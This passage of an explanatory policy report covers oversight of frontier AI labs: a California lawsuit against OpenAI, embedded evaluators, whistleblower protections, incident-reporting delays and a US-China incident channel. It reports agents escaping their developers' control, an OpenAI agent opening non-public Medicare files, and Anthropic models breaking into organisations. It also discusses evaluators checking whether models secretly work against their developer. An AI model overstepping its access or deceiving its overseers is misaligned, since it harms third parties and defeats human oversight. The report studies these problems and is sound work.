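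OpenAI could therefore be liable for what an unreleased model does, even if no AI law applied. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and the state still needs information from the company. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in September. In his complaint, he says the company answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He also refers to at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents.

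No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI said it had published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has. If Bonta's account of the subpoena is right, even a large state with legal powers has struggled to learn what happened inside one company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its models, records and staff. Unlike testers who see only a finished product, an embedded evaluator could examine systems the company never meant to release, and could reduce how long the company might break a pacing agreement without being noticed.

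In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement without waiting for its competitors. He said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could watch training and speak to staff.

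Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, which already had a joint business group with Anthropic, doesn't meet that standard. By early December there was no public report that Faculty had started work, though METR had by then spent months examining Anthropic's records under separate arrangements.

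Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks. Evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, it said, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could reveal when it had made major redactions.

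On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups. The details below come mainly from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the arrangement fell well short of what Altman had promised.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
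| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run only, which is narrower than METR had proposed; a second study is under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that stay internal |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

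OpenAI has brought in outsiders for fixed projects but has not given them continuing access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation can go far. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no agreed standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

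Apollo's publishing terms are better than they first appear. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unflattering, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement. Under METR's earlier arrangement for its Frontier Risk Report, a company could withdraw without readers knowing.

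The limits on Transluce matter more for secrecy, because its findings about OpenAI's internal models will not leave the company. thezvi also points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The Illinois audits should check this starting in 2028.

Even with unlimited access, a few people can't read everything a large company's agents do. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators with more time might rely less on agents, but they would also have more to read.

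### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees are often best placed to notice that a company has misdescribed an internal system. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Staff who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their legal costs, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

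California and Illinois require large developers to offer an anonymous internal way to report concerns. Davis Wright Tremaine says that in Illinois the company must update the employee who made the report every month and give its directors a summary every quarter, and that employees can also call a state hotline. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

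California's list of people who can receive a protected report doesn't include outside evaluators. This could matter in cases like one at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers in October for, it said, breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

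It isn't publicly clear who is right about the dismissals. But an employee who has watched them might well not tell an evaluator about a problem, and an embedded evaluator who hears only from cautious employees will learn less.

Protection is weaker when the work is classified. An engineer on a secret contract can't legally give classified records to a journalist or to California's attorney general. People who work for American intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress.

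In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence kept a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine from Congress for weeks, after government lawyers concluded that it didn't meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern". That definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and officials might treat a complaint as one if it came from a researcher who thought a model was secretly misaligned but couldn't prove it.

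A whistleblower in classified work can also lose their security clearance, and with it their job. Inspectors general can investigate this as retaliation, but since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, courts have generally declined to judge whether someone deserved to keep a clearance.

### How long two companies took to report incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the incident. OpenAI itself didn't know for at least the first month, so a stricter reporting rule would not have shortened that part of the delay, though better monitoring might have.

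OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia, depending on when in August it found out. That would have met California's 15-day deadline only if OpenAI found out on or after 26 August, and would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline regardless.

But those deadlines probably wouldn't have applied. IRMI's list of what counts as a critical safety incident in New York includes a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that opens private files doesn't obviously fit any of these. Even if it did, the report would have gone to an office in New York, not to the Australian government. Privacy or computer-crime laws might have required a separate notice.

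On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. The earliest break-in was in April, 13 to 17 weeks before the disclosure. That interval may include time before Anthropic knew about the breach, so it can't be compared directly with the 10 to 40 days for which OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident.

Both companies' voluntary disclosures were better than none, but they were slow. Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The average delay is probably longer than the known cases suggest, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found or disclosed.

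On 16 September, six days after notifying Australia, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents. It said it would favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If it does, it will report some incidents that the state laws don't cover, though nobody outside the company can force it to.

### Who is outside the rules

Government projects are the largest exception. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds it. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, all three American state laws exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of "catastrophic risk". A company that sold a modified model to the Pentagon would still have to report on its other internal systems, but it could probably leave out much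 of what the Pentagon did with the modified model.

All these laws rely on the developer to come forward. Even if they legally apply to a covert project, they can't be enforced against it until somebody finds it through its staff, chips or buildings.

The thresholds exclude smaller projects, and the excluded projects will be more capable each year. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, a developer could match Grok 4 with less than 10²⁶ operations after about a year and a half. The American laws would not cover that model, although they would have covered Grok 4. Matching Grok 4 below the EU's lower threshold would take just under four years. Lawmakers could lower the thresholds, but the laws would then also cover many ordinary models.

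Revenue thresholds are a separate problem because a company with no products, such as Safe Superintelligence, could have a very capable internal model and still earn less than $500 million. In California, it would have to report critical incidents if its model was large enough, but it wouldn't have to publish a framework or send the state summaries of its internal risks. The duty to publish a transparency report before releasing a model would have little effect on a company that didn't release any.

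The exemption makes sense if the aim is to spare small companies paperwork, but it also exempts a company that outsiders already have little chance to observe.

Firms in other countries may have no comparable duties. The EU can regulate foreign developers that sell their models in Europe, but it can't easily regulate those that don't. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, and explicitly exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Those rules therefore wouldn't cover a Chinese company's purely internal use of a model, though the Chinese government has many other ways to make companies disclose information.

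### What the United States and China have agreed to tell each other

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which matched closely except that the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where China wrote "AI".

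The channel was still unfinished in November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were creating a direct line that would let each quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its models. He also expected them to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. Report, an Azerbaijani news agency, covered his speech in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

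Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The Chinese account, summarised in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, included a promise of greater cooperation on AI.

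None of this publicly obliges either country to report anything specific. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the agreement would define an incident and who would be at each end of the line. Without a definition, it is unclear whether a stolen model, a cyberattack by an AI agent or a market crash would qualify.

The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war. They did not have to reveal how many weapons they had or what they were developing.

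An AI channel could be useful in the same limited way. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power station, a quick message might persuade China that the break-in wasn't a deliberate attack. But neither country would learn through the channel whether the other had a secret project, and neither has publicly agreed to give notice of new models or large training runs.

The American government can also pass on only what it knows, and no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report such incidents to it. In the autumn, the Super Intelligence Force was still considering whether a law should require this. If a company took as long to tell the American government as OpenAI took to tell Australia, a message to the Chinese government would arrive at least ten days after the company found out.
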